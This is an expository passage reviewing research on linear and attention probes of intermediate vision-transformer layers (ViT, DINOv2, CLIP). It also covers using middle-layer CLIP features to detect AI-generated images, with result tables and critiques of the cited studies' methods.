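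The 15 models were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. None of them is CLIP-style.

Across 18 datasets, probing the best place in the model instead of the last block's output helped more when that output did worse (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is unavoidable because high scores leave little room for improvement. The 307-million-parameter DINOv2 already scored 99.6% on flowers, so it could gain at most 0.4 points. On microscope images of cells in 1,139 classes, it rose from 4.8% to 10.2%. Some of the gain is also luck, because the researchers chose the best place by its test accuracy from eight candidates in every layer. They describe the findings as observational, not causal.

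### Which part of a block to probe

Most probes read the residual stream at the end of a block, but a block also computes several intermediate vectors. The table shows four of the eight vectors probed in the original ViT-B. Each number is the highest accuracy at any layer, in percent. "MLP input" means the normalised tokens that enter the MLP, after attention has added its output.

| Dataset | Block output | MLP input | MLP hidden units | MLP output |
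|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 92.20 | 85.30 | 89.98 |
| Flowers | 96.62 | 96.62 | 91.64 | 95.23 |
| Pets | 89.18 | 89.51 | 83.46 | 85.80 |
| Clip art | 48.33 | 48.37 | 49.34 | 40.97 |
| Sketches | 32.99 | 33.07 | 34.90 | 28.45 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75 | 67.75 | 71.15 | 60.90 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.80 | 59.95 | 63.35 | 58.00 |

When the shift was weak, the MLP input did best or nearly best, but its lead over the block output never exceeded 0.34 points. On pets, the lead was 12 images. On clip art, sketches and all five sets of damaged images, the hidden units did best, beating the block output by 1.0 to 3.7 points. They were 5 to 7 points worse on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, so they lose more accuracy on familiar images than they gain on unfamiliar ones. Under a strong shift, they also work only in the middle layers, and their accuracy drops steeply near the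 end of the network. The researchers therefore recommend the MLP input when the strength of the shift is unknown.

The hidden units have another advantage, which is size. There are 3,072 of them, while the other vectors in the table have 768 numbers, and the study has no control for this. The values just before the nonlinear function also number 3,072, and on the shifted datasets they scored about 2 to 4 points below the hidden units. This seems to rule out size as the explanation, but it doesn't. Those values are a linear function Ax + b of the MLP input x, and a linear probe with weights w computes

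w · (Ax + b) = (Aᵀw) · x + w · b,

which is just another linear probe on x. The extra numbers become useful only after the nonlinear function, when the probe acts as the second layer of a small network whose first layer is frozen. A fair control would replace A with random weights of the same size, apply the same nonlinear function and train the same probe.

The follow-up shows that moving to an earlier layer isn't always the most useful change. The hidden units were the best part of the block for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, but the best layer was most often the last. One possible reason is that these probes read the average of the patch tokens instead of the class token. Most of the models were also larger. Switching to the last layer's hidden units recovered 41.9% of the gain available from choosing the best layer and part of the block. Searching all layers but reading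 only the block output recovered 31.9%.

### Letting the probe weigh every layer

A probe can also take all the layers as input and learn which ones to use, much as some routers combine several layers to identify a task. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three CLIP-style models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and six others, which were supervised ViTs and DINOv2 models.

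Their probe takes two vectors from each layer, the class token and the average of the patch tokens, which makes 24 vectors for a 12-block model. It combines them with attention heads like the encoder's, except that the query is learned and the same for every image. With only two vectors, one from a middle layer with a score of 2 and one from the last layer with a score of 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. A linear classifier then uses the heads' combined outputs.

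Across 20 datasets, this probe beat a linear probe on the last layer's class token by an average of 5.54 points. It also reads different tokens and has far more parameters. For ten classes and a ViT-B, it has 4.7 million, while the simple probe has fewer than 8,000. Ciernik and colleagues included several intermediate versions, and averaging their results over the 20 datasets gives these gains over the simple probe, in percentage points:

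| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, class token and patch average | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| All layers, class token and patch average | 3.80 | 5.54 |
| Last layer, every token | not tested | 5.31 |

Adding the earlier layers gains 3.7 points even with the same kind of probe and the same two vectors per layer, so probe capacity can't explain most of the gain. The choice of tokens matters almost as much as the choice of layers. An attention probe on every token of the last layer gains 5.31 points, so much of the information missing from that layer's class token is still available in its patch tokens.

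Results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table shows the simple probe's accuracy, averaged over the nine models with every class weighted equally, and the gains in points for three attention probes.

| Dataset | Simple probe | Last layer, two vectors | Last layer, every token | All layers, two vectors each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 93.98% | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
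| CIFAR-100 | 85.45% | 0.87 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.89% | 1.82 | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (retina photographs) | 45.80% | 1.86 | 1.94 | 6.86 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 82.04% | 2.66 | 5.03 | 2.85 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.06% | 7.39 | 30.31 | 27.25 |

The simple probe does equally well on Pets and EuroSAT, but reading all layers eliminates about 70% of the errors on EuroSAT's satellite images and only about 5% of those on Pets. The probe that reads all layers puts most of its attention weight on the last layers for Pets and CIFAR, but gives more weight to the patch averages of middle layers for EuroSAT and a set of facial expressions.

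Large gains can also have causes other than unfamiliar images. The largest gain is on house numbers, where the probe has to read small digits, and the last layer's patch tokens alone do even better. On tissue samples, the larger probe overfits, and a linear probe on all layers gains more (5.32 points). Ciernik and colleagues suggest that averaging the patches dilutes the signal from the small area of tissue that determines the answer.

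Attention weights show which vectors a probe uses, but not whether it would do as well without them. Ciernik and colleagues therefore also trained a separate linear probe at each layer of four 12-block models, including CLIP's ViT-B/16. On EuroSAT and on traffic signs, accuracy peaked at layers 6 to 8. Within each model, these probes all have the same size and read the same kind of token, so this is the cleanest evidence that middle layers can be better for some images. In another test, on four datasets, an attention probe given every token from layers 3, 6, 9 and the last did better than probes given either every token from the last layer alone or two vectors from every layer. Earlier layers therefore add information that a probe doesn't get from the last layer, even when it reads every token there.

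Full fine-tuning was 7 to 15 points better than the all-layer probe on traffic signs, but the two were close on EuroSAT and CIFAR-100. The probe trained 36 times faster.

### Detecting AI-generated images

A good representation of meaning makes some tasks harder, such as detecting generated images. A photograph of a dog and a generated picture of one can have the same caption, so a detector has to rely on something the caption leaves out.

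CLIP's loss gives training a reason to remove such information. Suppose the final image vector is u = s + n, where s represents what the picture shows and n represents a fine trace left by the generator. If n is perpendicular to s and to every caption vector v, then

sim = ⟨s, v⟩ / (‖v‖ √(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)).

The trace n makes u longer without bringing it closer to any caption. If s has length 1 and n has length 0.5, every similarity shrinks by about 11%, so a match of 0.30 becomes 0.27. The gap between the right caption and the wrong ones also shrinks, which raises the loss when the model already picks the right one. Training can avoid this by shrinking n in the final vector, which doesn't require removing n from earlier layers. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) similarly uses a middle layer of CLIP because its method needs features that react to small changes in fine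 detail.

*AdaptPrompt* (Jiang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the end of the encoder helps to detect generated images. They froze CLIP's ViT-L/14 and trained a small adapter on its image features, along with text prompts for "real" and "fake". Together these have about 602,000 parameters, or 0.1% of the model. The training data were 100,000 real photographs and 100,000 images from Stable Diffusion. Both sets had the same mix of 20 kinds of object, so the subject of a picture gave no clue to whether it was real.

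The table compares the full encoder, the encoder without its final projection, and the encoder without the projection or the last block. It gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, and then accuracy, both in percent. Each figure is the mean over three families of generators: GANs (an older type), diffusion models and commercial tools.

| Method | Full encoder | No projection | No projection or last block |
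|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrompt | 97.40, 91.14 | 97.40, 91.14 | 98.60, 92.72 |
| Adapter only | 98.27, 92.50 | 98.27, 92.50 | 98.58, 91.29 |
| Prompts only | 97.01, 91.14 | 97.01, 91.14 | 97.46, 91.16 |
| Linear probe | 89.89, 82.59 | did not converge | 92.00, 84.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.75, 92.15 | 95.04, 89.38 | 95.59, 91.76 |

Removing the last block improved AdaptPrompt by 1.2 points of average precision and 1.6 points of accuracy. But the adapter alone lost 1.2 points of accuracy, and full fine-tuning became slightly worse on both measures, so the benefit is less consistent than Jiang and colleagues say. Fine-tuning can change what the last block does, which leaves less to gain from removing it. The full encoder still reaches 97.40%, so the last block at most weakens the traces.

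The results without the projection are harder to trust. With prompts only, the scores match those of the full encoder to two decimals on all 18 test sets that Jiang and colleagues list separately, which would be surprising for two separately trained detectors. The linear probe more likely failed because of a problem with the training procedure, such as badly scaled features, than because the features before the projection are not linearly separable, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. The projection is linear, so a linear probe before it can separate anything that one after it can.

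The choice of training images mattered far more than the last block. On images from commercial tools, the adapter alone had an average precision of 70.29% when trained on fakes from a GAN and 99.08% when trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced AdaptPrompt's average precision to between 68% and 77%, depending on the family of generators, which supports the idea that it relies on fine detail. The commercial tools in the test date from 2023, so current generators may leave weaker traces.

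*Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports results for detectors at many depths of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, whereas Jiang and colleagues removed only one block and didn't look for the best depth. Detectors on layers before the last usually did best. In ViT-B/16, detectors at different layers also made largely different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them.

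The first layers keep the most fine detail but separate real from generated images poorly, so fine detail is not all that matters. In *Layer Consistency Matters* (2026), the changes in CLIP's representation across layers 11, 12 and 13 separated the two well, while the changes in the early layers and between layers 22 and 23 did not. In *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026), the scores of real and generated images likewise overlapped at the first and last layers and separated best in between.

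*Layer Consistency Matters* suggests that generated images have realistic local textures that don't fit together across the picture, and that this mismatch becomes visible when middle layers combine textures into larger structures. For detectors that read the class token, a simpler possibility is that the token contains little information from the patches in the first few layers. Training detectors on those layers' patch tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.
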